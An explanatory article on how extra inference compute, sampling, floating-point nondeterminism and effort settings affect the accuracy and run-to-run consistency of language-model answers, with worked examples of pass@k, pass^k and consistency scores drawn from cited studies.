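# Does more inference compute make AI answers more reliable, or only more accurate?

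## What is the difference between an accurate system and a reliable one?

Inference compute is the computation a trained AI model uses to answer a request. For language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, people mostly measure it in tokens, the units of text that models read and write. A token is about three quarters of an English word, and providers bill by the token. A one-line factual reply takes a few dozen tokens. A hard mathematics problem can take tens of thousands, most of them used to work through the problem before answering.

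Users can largely choose how much inference compute a model uses, and they can change the amount from one request to the next without retraining the model. Using more usually raises the average score on a test. It is harder to tell whether it also makes the system reliable, because an average can hide inconsistent results. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline's customer service agent. An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a database. Given the same refund request and the same policy, this agent approves the refund in three runs out of five and denies it in the other two. Its accuracy over thousands of customers might look respectable, even though chance decides whether this customer gets the refund.

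### Three ways to spend more compute

The most direct way to use more inference compute is to let the model write for longer before it answers. A reasoning model is a language model trained to produce a long chain of intermediate reasoning, in which it splits the problem into cases, does calculations, checks them and sometimes abandons an approach. Users adjust the length with an effort setting (a named level such as low, medium, high or max) or a thinking budget (a numerical limit or target for reasoning tokens). All the extra compute goes into one continuous text. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that this method is simple to run, but a model that misreads the problem early can recover only by correcting itself later in the same text.

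Another way is to take several samples. A model normally picks each token partly at random, so the same question can yield a different solution on each run. The system collects n complete answers and uses a rule to choose one. Majority voting (or self-consistency) returns the most frequent answer. Best-of-n returns the answer that a checker rates highest. The checker may be a test suite, a proof checker, another language model or a reward model (a model that outputs a score for an answer). The samples do not depend on each other, so they can run at the same time. Ten samples use about ten times as much compute as one but need not take much longer. The choice of rule matters a great deal, because the system can generate a correct answer and still return a wrong one.

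Finally, in sequential revision, the model receives its own finished answer with an instruction to find faults and write a better version, perhaps for several rounds. Each round produces a complete answer, which the next round can improve or make worse. Hariri and colleagues group revision with longer reasoning because both extend a single text. They class search separately, because a program scores partial solutions, extends the promising ones and drops the rest. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, makes a broader distinction between serial compute, which goes into one long run, and parallel compute, which is divided among several runs. Many practical systems combine methods. The choice is also becoming more important, since AISI found that newer models benefit disproportionately from additional compute.

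### One task, many runs

A task's success rate, p, is the share of runs that would succeed if the same model attempted the task a great many times with the same settings and input. It can only be estimated, and seven successes in ten runs suggest a value near 0.7, with a wide margin of error. Accuracy on a test is the mean of p across its tasks. Benchmarks typically report accuracy from one run per task, which is enough to estimate the mean but not each task's p.

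Rerun agreement is the probability that two reruns of a task give the same result. If only right or wrong counts and each run succeeds with probability p, both runs succeed with probability p² and both fail with probability (1 − p)². They agree in either case, and disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). Comparing the answers is stricter, since two wrong runs may give different answers. If a system names a different wrong city each time it is asked for the capital of Australia, its runs always agree on right or wrong but never on the answer.

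Two more measures describe k runs of a task. Pass@k is the probability that at least one run succeeds, 1 − (1 − p)^k, and pass^k ("pass hat k") is the probability that all of them do, p^k. Each is averaged over tasks to give the figure for a whole test. Researchers devised pass@k for code generation, where a test suite can pick out a program that works. A customer service agent has only one attempt at each request, so *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k to agent testing.

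Their test puts an agent in a simulated shop or airline with a database, a written policy and a customer played by another language model. A run succeeds if the database ends up in the one correct state and the agent has given the customer all the necessary information. GPT-4o, the strongest model they tried, succeeded in about 61% of single runs on the retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight runs of the same task, was below 25%. The simulated customer's wording also varies between runs, so the drop reflects both the agent's own variability and its sensitivity to wording.

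Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k from n runs of a task, c of which succeed. They divide the number of possible groups of k runs that are all successes by the total number of possible groups of k. They do this because raising c/n to the power k gives too high a figure on average. With six successes in eight runs, 15 of the 70 possible groups of four are all successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 21%. Raising 0.75 to the fourth power would give 32%.

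Rabanser and colleagues measure repeatability with an outcome-consistency score, the mean over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the probability of success on a task. A task scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The formula follows from the variance of a right-or-wrong outcome, p(1 − p), which peaks at ¼. Dividing the variance by that peak and subtracting the result from one gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². The score also equals twice the right-or-wrong agreement minus one, so either measure can be calculated from the other.

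Readers who look up these scores should check the date, because some were published before a correction. The February 2026 preprint divided each task's variance by p(1 − p) when it should have divided by the maximum of that expression, ¼. As a result, every task with mixed results got the same score, whether the system succeeded once in five runs or three times. Readers spotted the mistake and the team corrected it. The consistency scores of 30% to 75% that Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave for a general audience in *New Paper* predate the correction.

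### Two systems that both score 80%

Suppose two systems, Fixed and Scattered, take a test of 100 tasks. Fixed solves the same 80 tasks every time and fails the other 20. Scattered has a 0.8 chance of solving each task on any attempt.

| Measure | Fixed | Scattered |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| pass@4 | 80% | 99.8% |
| pass^4 | 80% | 41% |
| Right-or-wrong agreement of two reruns | 100% | 68% |
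| Outcome-consistency score | 1 | 0.36 |

One run of the test would hardly distinguish the two systems, because Fixed gets exactly 80 tasks right and Scattered usually gets between about 76 and 84. After four runs, Scattered has failed at least once on about 59 of the 100 tasks, compared with 20 for Fixed.

Rabanser and colleagues prefer a system like Fixed, because its owner can find the failing tasks, debug them and put guardrails around them. This works only if the owner can recognise the bad cases in advance. A list of 20 failed test items is of limited help if tomorrow's requests are all new and nobody can tell which of them resemble the 20. Scattered has an advantage where a dependable checker exists, since four attempts at a task will almost always include a good one. Rerunning Scattered can also warn of errors, because two runs give different verdicts on a task 32% of the time, whereas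 rerunning Fixed never exposes an error.

A system that is always wrong gets a perfect consistency score of 1, so consistency alone is not a virtue. Zhou, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a milder case in *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models*, where they ran 16 models five times on each of 100 recent programming problems. Under the more detailed of their two prompts, a small model called Qwen-Turbo passed 34.4% of runs and passed all five runs on 32% of problems. The gap between those figures was the smallest of any model, which made Qwen-Turbo the steadiest by this measure, because it failed nearly every run on the problems it could not solve.

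Real systems lie somewhere between Fixed and Scattered. Hariri and colleagues ran the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, at its high effort setting, 80 times on each of 3,600 questions from SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge. Its accuracy was 45%, its pass@80 was 82% and its pass^80 was 9.5%. Both pass@80 and pass^80 would have been 45% if the model had behaved like Fixed, and practically 100% and zero, respectively, if it had behaved like Scattered. The model got 341 questions right in all 80 runs and 650 wrong in all 80. On the other 72%, it was right in some runs and wrong in others. Eighty straight successes is a strict standard, since even a model with a 99% chance of success on each run of a task would achieve it less than half the time.

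### Why accuracy and agreement move together

It would be convenient if accuracy and agreement were separate dials. They are not, because both depend on the same p.

| Success rate p | pass^2 | Disagreement of two reruns | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 18% | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 32% | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 18% | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 98% | 2% | 0.96 |

Suppose a larger compute budget raises a task's chance of success, p, from 0.1 to 0.5. Accuracy goes up, and pass^2 rises from 1% to 25%, but two runs now disagree 50% of the time, up from 18%, because the task no longer fails consistently. If p rises further, to 0.9, disagreement falls back to 18%, with success now the usual outcome. The same increase in compute can therefore make results less consistent on a test's hard tasks and more consistent on its middling ones, so the overall effect on consistency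 depends on the mix of tasks.

So a rise in pass^k does not by itself show any gain beyond accuracy, because every increase in p raises pass^k, including the increases that make a task less repeatable. Accuracy is hard to remove from such a measure. *SEATauBench* (2026), a version of the customer service test in Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by pass@1 and uses the ratio as a measure of robustness. The ratio is the chance that two more runs succeed once a first run has succeeded, and it correctly equals 1 for a system like Fixed. But for a task with success rate p the ratio is p², so in the example above it rises from 0.01 to 0.25 even though the reruns agree less often.

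The cleaner test is to compare agreement at equal accuracy. A little algebra shows what is left to compare. Write a for the accuracy and V for the variance of p from task to task. The mean consistency score is then

(2a − 1)² + 4V.

The first term depends only on accuracy and sets the minimum consistency a system can have. A system has this minimum when its success rate is the same on every task, as Scattered's is. The second term grows as the tasks separate into ones the system can do and ones it cannot. The minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy and 0.81 at 95%. A vendor could therefore raise Scattered's success rate on every task from 0.8 to 0.95 and truthfully advertise that consistency had more than doubled, although the system would still have the lowest consistency possible for its accuracy.

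In the programming experiment by Zhou and colleagues, two models were about equally accurate but differed in consistency. With the detailed prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 53.8% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 52.8%. Of the 100 problems, Gemini passed all five runs on 36 and Claude on 43. Gemini's average variance per problem was about twice as high, which means that two of its runs on the same problem disagreed about twice as often. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would have ranked Gemini first, although Claude was more consistent. Both models have newer successors, and with 100 problems a difference of seven could be partly luck.

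A system that is always right is also perfectly consistent, so the distinction between accuracy and reliability will stop mattering if models become good enough. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this holds at the limit, but they reply that models are far from it on realistic agent tasks. By the formula, the minimum agreement between reruns rises as accuracy nears 100%. At 99% accuracy, two reruns can disagree at most about 2% of the time. How accurate a system must be before reliability stops being a separate issue depends on the work. For unsupervised work with high stakes, Rabanser and colleagues put that point between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy.

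### Recovering agreement from published scores

Few publications give rerun agreement, but many give pass@1 and pass@2, and those two are enough. For a single task, pass@2 is 1 − (1 − p)², which multiplies out to 2p − p². The p² in that expression is pass^2, and p is pass@1. Rearranging, and averaging over tasks, gives

pass^2 = 2 × pass@1 − pass@2.

If a model card lists 60% for pass@1 and 70% for pass@2, then pass^2, the share of cases in which both runs succeed, is 50%. The 20-point gap between pass@2 and pass^2 is the share of cases in which the two runs disagree, and the outcome-consistency score is 0.6.

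Hariri and colleagues give a more general form of this identity. For any number of runs k, it uses a list of probabilities: that of at least one success, of at least two, and so on up to k. The list starts with pass@k and ends with pass^k, and its average is always the accuracy. With two runs, the list has only those two entries, so at a fixed accuracy any gain in pass^2 lowers pass@2 by the same amount. A system that becomes more repeatable without becoming more accurate is therefore less likely to succeed at least once in two runs.

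The pass@1 and pass@2 figures must come from the same tasks and settings, and the runs must be independent. A second attempt that starts from the first attempt's error message is not independent. The consistency score is also sensitive to rounding because it depends on a small difference. An error of one percentage point in the gap between pass@1 and pass@2 changes the score by 0.04. Calculating consistency over three runs also requires a published pass@3, since pass^3 is 3 × pass@1 − 3 × pass@2 + pass@3.

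### Wider senses of reliability

Consistency is only part of what people mean when they call a colleague or a machine reliable. Rabanser and colleagues studied how engineers in aviation, nuclear power, car-making and industrial process control treat reliability. They found the same four dimensions across these fields and split them into twelve metrics.

In this framework, consistency covers the outcome score and also whether an agent takes similar steps in a similar order and uses similar amounts of time and money. Robustness means continuing to work well when conditions change, for example when a tool times out, a database returns its columns in a new order, or a customer rewords a request without changing its meaning. Predictability concerns whether failures can be foreseen. An agent that claims 90% confidence should be right nine times in ten, and it should be more confident on tasks it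 gets right than on those it gets wrong. Safety means only that the agent keeps to its constraints and that its failures do limited harm. Two file-management agents may both have 80% accuracy while one occasionally misnames a folder and the other occasionally deletes shared documents permanently.

These properties need not improve together, or as fast as accuracy. Princeton University's *Key Findings*, from the same project, reports that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose steadily. For inference compute, the main concern is whether the same request gives consistent results when it is run again. Longer reasoning, sampling and revision all change the odds of each outcome, and repeated runs show how those odds have changed. Cost is nearly as important, because the user pays for the extra tokens. Rabanser and colleagues give the example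 of a data-analysis agent that uses 1,000 tokens on one run and 50,000 on an identical request, which would disrupt most budgets even if both answers were right.

How much reliability matters depends on the job. A tool that produced the same ideas every time would be a poor one for brainstorming. A programmer who reviews each suggestion from a coding assistant can tolerate some variation, because they can reject the bad ones. If an agent issues refunds without human review, a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures may make it unsuitable, even though the same rate would be tolerable in the coding assistant.

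## Why does the same request give different answers?

Much of the variation between reruns is deliberate. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. A 10,000-token chain of reasoning contains 10,000 such draws, and each can affect everything after it.

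### Random sampling and temperature

A setting called temperature, T, controls how much chance enters each draw. The software divides every logit by T before it computes the probabilities, so token i, with logit y_i, has probability

exp(y_i / T) / Σ_j exp(y_j / T).

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with logits 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the first has a 73% chance of being chosen. At 0.5 its chance rises to 88%, and at 2 it falls to 62%. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the top-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

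In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) measured how temperature affects answer consistency on multiple-choice questions of general knowledge. They asked each question ten times and calculated the share of questions for which at least nine of the ten answers matched. For Llama-3-8B-instruct, a small model, that share fell from 79% at a temperature of 0.3 to 50% at 1.0. For the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, it fell from 96% to 87%, while average accuracy hardly changed (82.6% against 82.3%).

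However, lowering the temperature can reduce accuracy. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine small reasoning models on mathematics and found that higher temperatures gave better peak accuracy but less stable results. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), a temperature above zero gave the best overall accuracy in 40% of comparisons.

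Hochlehnert and colleagues also ran each model with 20 different seeds. A seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, so changing it affects only the random draws. One of their tests, AIME'24, has only 30 questions, so each question is worth 3.3 points. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds. Fifteen points seems too high for a standard deviation, because independent coin tosses on all 30 questions would produce one of only about 9 points. It may be the difference in score between a lucky seed and an unlucky one. Even so, the gains that several research groups had published for improved versions of one model fell entirely within that model's own variation across seeds. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs.

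### Why temperature zero is not enough

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, but it often gives different text for the same request because of the way computers round numbers.

Models calculate with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. Suppose a format keeps three digits and the numbers are 1000, 4, 4 and 4. Added from left to right, they total 1000, because 1004 rounds back to 1000 each time a 4 is added. Added in pairs, they total 1010, because the first pair again rounds to 1000 but the second makes 8, and 1008 rounds to 1010. The exact sum is 1012. BF16, a 16-bit format widely used for running language models, is slightly less precise than this example, and each logit results from very many such sums.

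The order of addition depends on how busy the server is. To use its chips efficiently, a server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes from moment to moment. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a row of four numbers. If the row is alone in the batch, the chip splits it between two processing units and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If four rows arrive together, both units have enough work without splitting any row, so the chip adds each row from left to right. These are the two orders in the example above.

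*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) attributes the variation in ordinary text generation to the other requests a server receives. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would return exactly the same outputs, but no user controls what other users send. The paper rejects the common explanation that answers vary because processing units add their numbers in whatever order they finish. A graphics chip that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives the same result down to the last bit. Earlier evidence in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) fits this account. A Llama model whose outputs varied through a commercial service became fully repeatable on the researchers' own chips with the speed optimisations off.

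### How one token changes the rest

A rounding error in a logit usually doesn't change which token is chosen, because the leading token is well ahead, but it can when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from two runs of the same question. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose a different word. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compares runs of the same model in BF16 and in FP16, another 16-bit format. A small model's two outputs diverged on 59 mathematics prompts, and on 30 of those the top two tokens were exactly tied where the outputs split.

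Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in requests run one at a time and then repeated under a realistic server load. The two versions typically matched for hundreds of tokens. After the first mismatch, they rarely matched again for more than a short stretch, because the model was now continuing a different text.

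### What it costs to make reruns identical

To fix this, Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the basic operations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant operations, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical. The faster of two versions took 42 seconds to generate a separate set of 1,000 short texts, compared with 26 seconds for the standard software. Two popular open-source programs for serving models, vLLM and SGLang, have since adopted the approach. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes its use in SGLang.

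Making results repeatable can reduce output much more on a busy server. Gond and colleagues found that when one request out of eleven needed a repeatable result, switching the whole batch to batch-invariant mode cut total output by 56%. Their alternative generates text at full speed, then rechecks only the requests that need repeatable results, in fixed-size blocks, and backs up if a token differs. Zhao and colleagues instead pad every batch to the same size during generation, which gave 15% to 324% more output than the batch-invariant approach. Their method no longer guarantees repeatable results if the hardware, software version or number format changes.

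Getting the same output on every rerun helps with debugging and audits, but it doesn't raise a task's chance of success. If a model solves a problem in 60% of sampled runs, a deterministic server will return the same answer every time, whether it is right or wrong. A customer who words the request slightly differently may get a different answer. If tested only on exact repeats, the Scattered system from the previous section could look like the Fixed one, but its owner would be no better able to predict which new requests would fail.

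Customers of commercial services mostly can't buy even exact repeats of an answer. OpenAI describes its seed parameter as a best effort. It also returns a fingerprint of the server configuration, and expects outputs to be "mostly" identical if the seed, settings and fingerprint all match. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, warns that some variation is not uncommon even then. Users in the OpenAI forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* report that the company has deprecated the parameter in its older interface and left it out of the newer one. LangChain, which makes software for building on language models, also describes the seed for Google's models as a best effort without a guarantee.

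Some providers have also removed the temperature control. Anthropic tells developers to omit temperature and the related sampling settings for Claude Fable 5.2, its leading public model, in which thinking is always on. For the previous version, AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 1.0 as the only permitted temperature. Users of these models can choose the effort setting but cannot request greedy decoding.

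### Different text, same answer

Whether any of this matters depends on what has to match. Atil and colleagues ran five models ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks, with temperature zero and a fixed seed. They used two measures of total agreement. TARr@10 is the share of questions on which all ten raw texts are identical, character for character. TARa@10 requires only that the ten extracted answers agree, whether or not they are right. These are some of the results for GPT-4o, with a few worked examples in the prompt:

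| Task | Median accuracy | Same text in all ten runs | Same answer in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following directions | 98.8% | 46% | 99.6% |
| Spotting a joke in an altered name | 90.8% | 0% | 95.2% |
| Professional accounting | 74.5% | 4.6% | 66.7% |
| College mathematics | 69% | 0% | 50% |

On the joke task, GPT-4o's ten replies to a question were never all identical in wording, but it nearly always chose the same answer. On college mathematics, the answers varied too. All these models are now old, but the difference is a good reason to ask whether a claim of "consistency" refers to wording or to answers. A change of wording that a human reader can ignore may break a program that extracts the answer from the reply.

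Atil and colleagues found gaps of up to 15 points between the best and worst of ten actual runs. They also report a gap of up to 70 points between pass@10, which counts a question as correct if any of the ten runs gets it right, and pass^10, which requires all ten to get it right. For the Mixtral model on college mathematics, these scores were 75% and 3%, though no single run scored either. Zhao and colleagues mistakenly cite the 70-point figure as a gap between observed outcomes.

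A model can write different code for the same problem and still get the same test result. Du and colleagues found that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote identical code in the BF16 and FP16 number formats on only 26.2% of problems, but the two versions had the same test result on 97.6%. The same model's results changed more often on school mathematics. Of 100 problems, it solved nine only in BF16 and ten only in FP16. These 19 changes almost cancelled out, so its accuracy was 27% in BF16 and 28% in FP16.

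### Why longer reasoning cuts both ways

Longer outputs contain more near-ties between tokens, so two greedy runs have more chances to differ. If each token had a one in 10,000 chance of flipping between runs, a 500-token reply would have a 95% chance of coming out identical, and a 10,000-token chain of reasoning would have a 37% chance. Real flips are less evenly spread, and reasoning text seems to contain more near-ties than ordinary prose. Du and colleagues found that exact agreement was 10 to 15 points lower for reasoning models than for ordinary chat models of the same size. Atil and colleagues found that longer outputs also had lower agreement on the answer, though harder questions may cause both the length and the disagreement.

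Yuan and colleagues measured the effect with greedy decoding on twelve server set-ups, which differed in the type and number of chips and the batch size. In BF16, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model on AIME'24 had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the set-ups. The length of its response to a given question had an average standard deviation of about 9,190 tokens, which made the price hard to predict for anyone paying by the token. A comparable non-reasoning model varied by only 1.7 points and 211 tokens, although its limit of 2,048 tokens per answer, against 32,768 for the reasoning model, left it less room to vary. In FP32, a 32-bit format with far smaller rounding errors, both kinds of variation almost disappeared on this test, but FP32 doubles memory use and running time.

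Longer reasoning also gives a model more chances to return to the same answer, because it can notice and correct a slip, and because an algebra problem usually has several valid routes to one result. Figures from Yuan and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how often this happens. On MATH500, a test of 500 mostly easier problems, more than 90% of the DeepSeek model's BF16 solutions diverged somewhere across the twelve set-ups, but the standard deviation of its accuracy was only 1.04 points. If p is the chance of answering a question correctly and outcomes on different questions are independent, the variance of the score is the average of p(1 − p) divided by the number of questions. The average is then 500 × 0.0104², or about 0.054, and two runs would disagree on right or wrong for twice that share, about 11% of questions. On AIME'24 the same calculation gives about 50%, the rate at which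 two coin tosses disagree. Both percentages are imprecise because twelve set-ups are few for estimating a standard deviation, but the gap is large. The texts diverged on both tests, but they led back to the same result much more often on MATH500.

### Agents and changing surroundings

When a model works as an agent, events outside it can change its input from one run to the next. A web search can return new pages, a slow tool can time out, and an earlier run may have altered the database that the next run reads. In the customer-service test described earlier, the simulated customer's wording also changed from run to run. Batch-invariant arithmetic cannot make the model produce the same output when its input is different.

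The software around the model can change during a task too. In October 2026, OpenAI (2026) began letting developers replace an agent's list of tools in the middle of a session. It also made context compaction, which shortens the record of earlier steps to save space, run in the background by default. If the shortened record replaces the full one at different steps in two runs, the model continues from different text even though the task and settings are the same. An optional feature periodically adds the current time, which differs on every run.

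Differences between runs can also grow when an agent acts on them, whereas a change in a chatbot's wording ends with the reply. A one-token difference can lead an agent to open a different file, or to send an email that it didn't send in the previous run, and its next step then starts from a different situation. A long task has many points at which this can happen.

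## What does an effort setting control, and do models keep to it?

An effort setting adds an instruction to the request, and the developer has trained the model to write more or less reasoning in response. Developers implement these settings in several ways, most of which influence the length of the reasoning but don't determine it exactly.

### How developers build the levels

OpenAI's gpt-oss models receive the setting as a line in the system prompt, the text before the user's message, that gives the reasoning effort as low, medium or high. Raschka, in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, notes that such a line would not work on just any model, because the model must first learn what the words mean. OpenAI has not published how it taught gpt-oss, but Raschka describes two usual methods. One is to train on example answers, with short reasoning after "low" and long reasoning after "high".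 The other is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer can deduct more points for length when the prompt says "low".

The Chinese company DeepSeek took the second route. Its report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes one mode without reasoning and two with it, Think High and Think Max. For each mode, DeepSeek trained specialist models with a different length penalty and context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once). It then merged the specialists into one model by distillation. The merged model wrote its own answers, and training moved its next-token probabilities towards those of the specialists. Think Max also adds a paragraph to the system prompt with instructions to write out every intermediate step and rejected hypothesis.

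Moonshot, another Chinese company, gave Kimi K3 a token budget for each training problem. According to Raschka's summary of its technical report, Moonshot first trained a max-effort specialist with large budgets, then lowered the budgets to produce high-effort and low-effort versions. It repeated this for each of three areas (general tasks, general agents and coding agents) and merged the nine specialists into one model.

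Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines Lab, takes a number between 0 and 1 in place of a named effort level. During reinforcement learning, the developers put the number in the system message and penalized the model for every token it generated, with a larger penalty at lower effort. They have not published the formula. Aggarwal and Welleck's *L1* (2025) went further and trained a model to use the number of reasoning tokens requested in the prompt. The reward falls as the model's token count moves further from that number.

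Alibaba's Qwen3 models also accept a thinking budget. When the reasoning reaches the limit, the software stops it, inserts an instruction to stop thinking, and has the model answer from what it has written so far. Raschka reports that Alibaba did not explicitly train this ability. NVIDIA did train it in Nemotron 3 Ultra, by cutting reasoning texts at random points and teaching the model to go straight to the final answer. A forced stop limits the reasoning while it is running, whereas the other methods train a tendency that the model can depart from on any particular request.

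### A length penalty in numbers

Kimi K3's training on simple tasks with checkable answers rewards keeping to the token budget as well as being correct. A correct answer within the budget earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0. Any answer that exceeds the budget earns −1, even if it is correct.

Suppose a model has a short and a long method for one kind of problem. The short method always fits the budget and is right 70% of the time. The long method is right 90% of the time, but a fifth of its runs exceed the low-effort budget. If overruns are equally common among right and wrong answers, the long method scores an average of 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.52 points at low effort. At max effort, every run fits the budget.

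| Method | Chance of a right answer | Average reward at low effort | Average reward at max effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 70% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Long | 90% | 0.52 | 0.90 |

Training therefore favours the short method at low effort and the long one at max effort, and accuracy on these problems rises from 70% to 90%.

Now suppose that a quarter of the training problems are of another kind, on which the short method is right 80% of the time and the long one only 75%, because the model sometimes abandons a correct answer as it keeps reasoning. If the model cannot distinguish the two kinds, its best option at max effort is to use one method for every problem. Training still favours the long method, which gets an average reward of 0.86, compared with 0.73 for the short one. More effort therefore raises average accuracy but lowers accuracy on a quarter of the problems.

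The reward doesn't prevent this, because it scores each attempt separately, without comparing the max-effort and low-effort answers to the same problem. Chance also causes reversals. Even on the first kind of problem, one run at each level will produce a right answer at low effort and a wrong one at max effort 7% of the time (0.7 × 0.1).

### What providers promise

In their documentation from 2025 and early 2026, the large American providers described their effort settings and thinking budgets as approximate guides. OpenAI described effort as guidance on how many reasoning tokens to generate. Anthropic called its effort setting a signal about behaviour and its numerical thinking budget a target. Google warned that Gemini 2.5 might overrun or undershoot its thinking budget, and described Gemini 3's levels as relative allowances. The firm limit in these services is a separate cap on total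 output, including reasoning. If the reasoning uses up the cap, the user can pay for a reply that contains no answer.

Besides reasoning, the effort setting also changes how much an agent plans and how many tools it calls, according to Anthropic's documentation, cited in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026). At a lower setting, an agent may therefore skip a check that the user was counting on, as well as think less.

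Effort settings have no common scale or default. Kimi's *Reasoning Effort* lists low, high and max for Kimi K3, which always reasons and defaults to max. The gpt-oss models default to medium. Thinking Machines' *Thinking effort* says that Inkling's software defaults to 0.9, and that named presets in other companies' interfaces may correspond to different numbers. Someone who switches models and keeps the default may move from a middle level to the highest one without noticing. Two models compared "at high effort" may also do quite different amounts of reasoning.

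### A ceiling or a multiplier?

Two experiments from 2026 reached opposite conclusions about what an effort setting does. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) gave the two gpt-oss models six kinds of reasoning task at low, medium and high effort. On arithmetic, the average number of reasoning tokens was practically the same at every level. It varied more, though modestly, on tasks with longer reasoning, such as logic problems. Hu and Wang concluded that the setting puts an upper limit on the length of reasoning, and that training determines how much the model writes below that limit.

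Sun and colleagues tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, and found that effort behaves more like a fixed multiplier on computation than a ceiling. The models generally used more computation at higher effort levels, even on tasks they solved at every level. If effort were only a ceiling, a model that needs little reasoning for a task should use about the same amount at every setting.

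The ceiling is an inference from small changes in length, and Hu and Wang's tasks leave little room for large ones, since a model has hardly anything left to do once it has added two numbers. The same gpt-oss models behave differently on harder material. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (*Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, 2026) ran them on graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. They paired high-effort and lower-effort runs of the same question and compared them after 512 reasoning tokens. The lower-effort run had finished while the high-effort run was still going in 13.5% to 73.7% of pairs, depending on the model, test and level.

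Hu and Wang's main result also does not show whether an effort setting acts as a multiplier or a ceiling. They found that models write more on problems that take people longer, and that this relationship is about equally strong at every effort level. They measured it by correlating the logarithm of the token count with the logarithm of human response time. Multiplying every token count by three adds a constant to its logarithm and leaves the correlation unchanged, so a pure multiplier would have produced the same stable correlations as a ceiling.

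A penalty per token, like the one in Inkling's training, can explain both findings. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and the penalty is 1 point per 100,000 tokens. Another 10,000 tokens of checking then loses 0.1 points, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. At a fifth of the penalty, it is worthwhile if it raises the chance by more than 2 percentage points. On a simple sum, further checking gains nothing at either penalty, so the length stays the same. On a programming task, there is nearly always another test to run or file to read, so a lower penalty leads to more work even when the first attempt was already right. Not all the developers of the models that Sun and colleagues tested used this kind of reward, so it can explain the pattern but doesn't prove how each model came to show it.

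The kind of task affects the cost more than the named effort setting does. Raising effort may add almost nothing to the cost of short, closed questions, but it can add a great deal to the cost of open-ended agent work, including tasks that didn't need the extra effort.

### When the prompt states a limit

Users can also write a token limit into the prompt. Carlon and colleagues tested how closely Qwen3-14B follows such a limit by telling it to be concise and giving it reasoning limits from 512 to 16,384 tokens. On GPQA Diamond, the median reasoning length rose from about 3,740 tokens under the tightest limit to 3,925 under the loosest. On MMLU-Pro, it stayed between 881 and 929 tokens. Raising the limit 32-fold lengthened the reasoning by about 5% at most.

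Carlon and colleagues summarise this with the slope of log reasoning length against log limit. A model that always reasoned up to the limit would have a slope of 1. Qwen3-14B's slopes were 0.012 and 0.018, so doubling the limit lengthened its reasoning by about 1%.

The share of GPQA runs that stayed within the limit rose from 1.9% to 99.2% because the limit had moved from well below the model's usual length to well above it. The model wrote about as much as before, so the 99.2% figure is not evidence of good control. Any claim that a model keeps to its budget 99% of the time should therefore also state how much the model would have written without a budget.

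The prompt did shorten typical reasoning by 12% to 17% compared with no instruction, but it seems to have worked as a general request for brevity, whatever number it contained. Carlon and colleagues could recover the stated limit from the model's internal activations at the end of the prompt, with 94% accuracy on GPQA Diamond and 91% on MMLU-Pro. Once the reasoning began, that accuracy mostly fell to chance.

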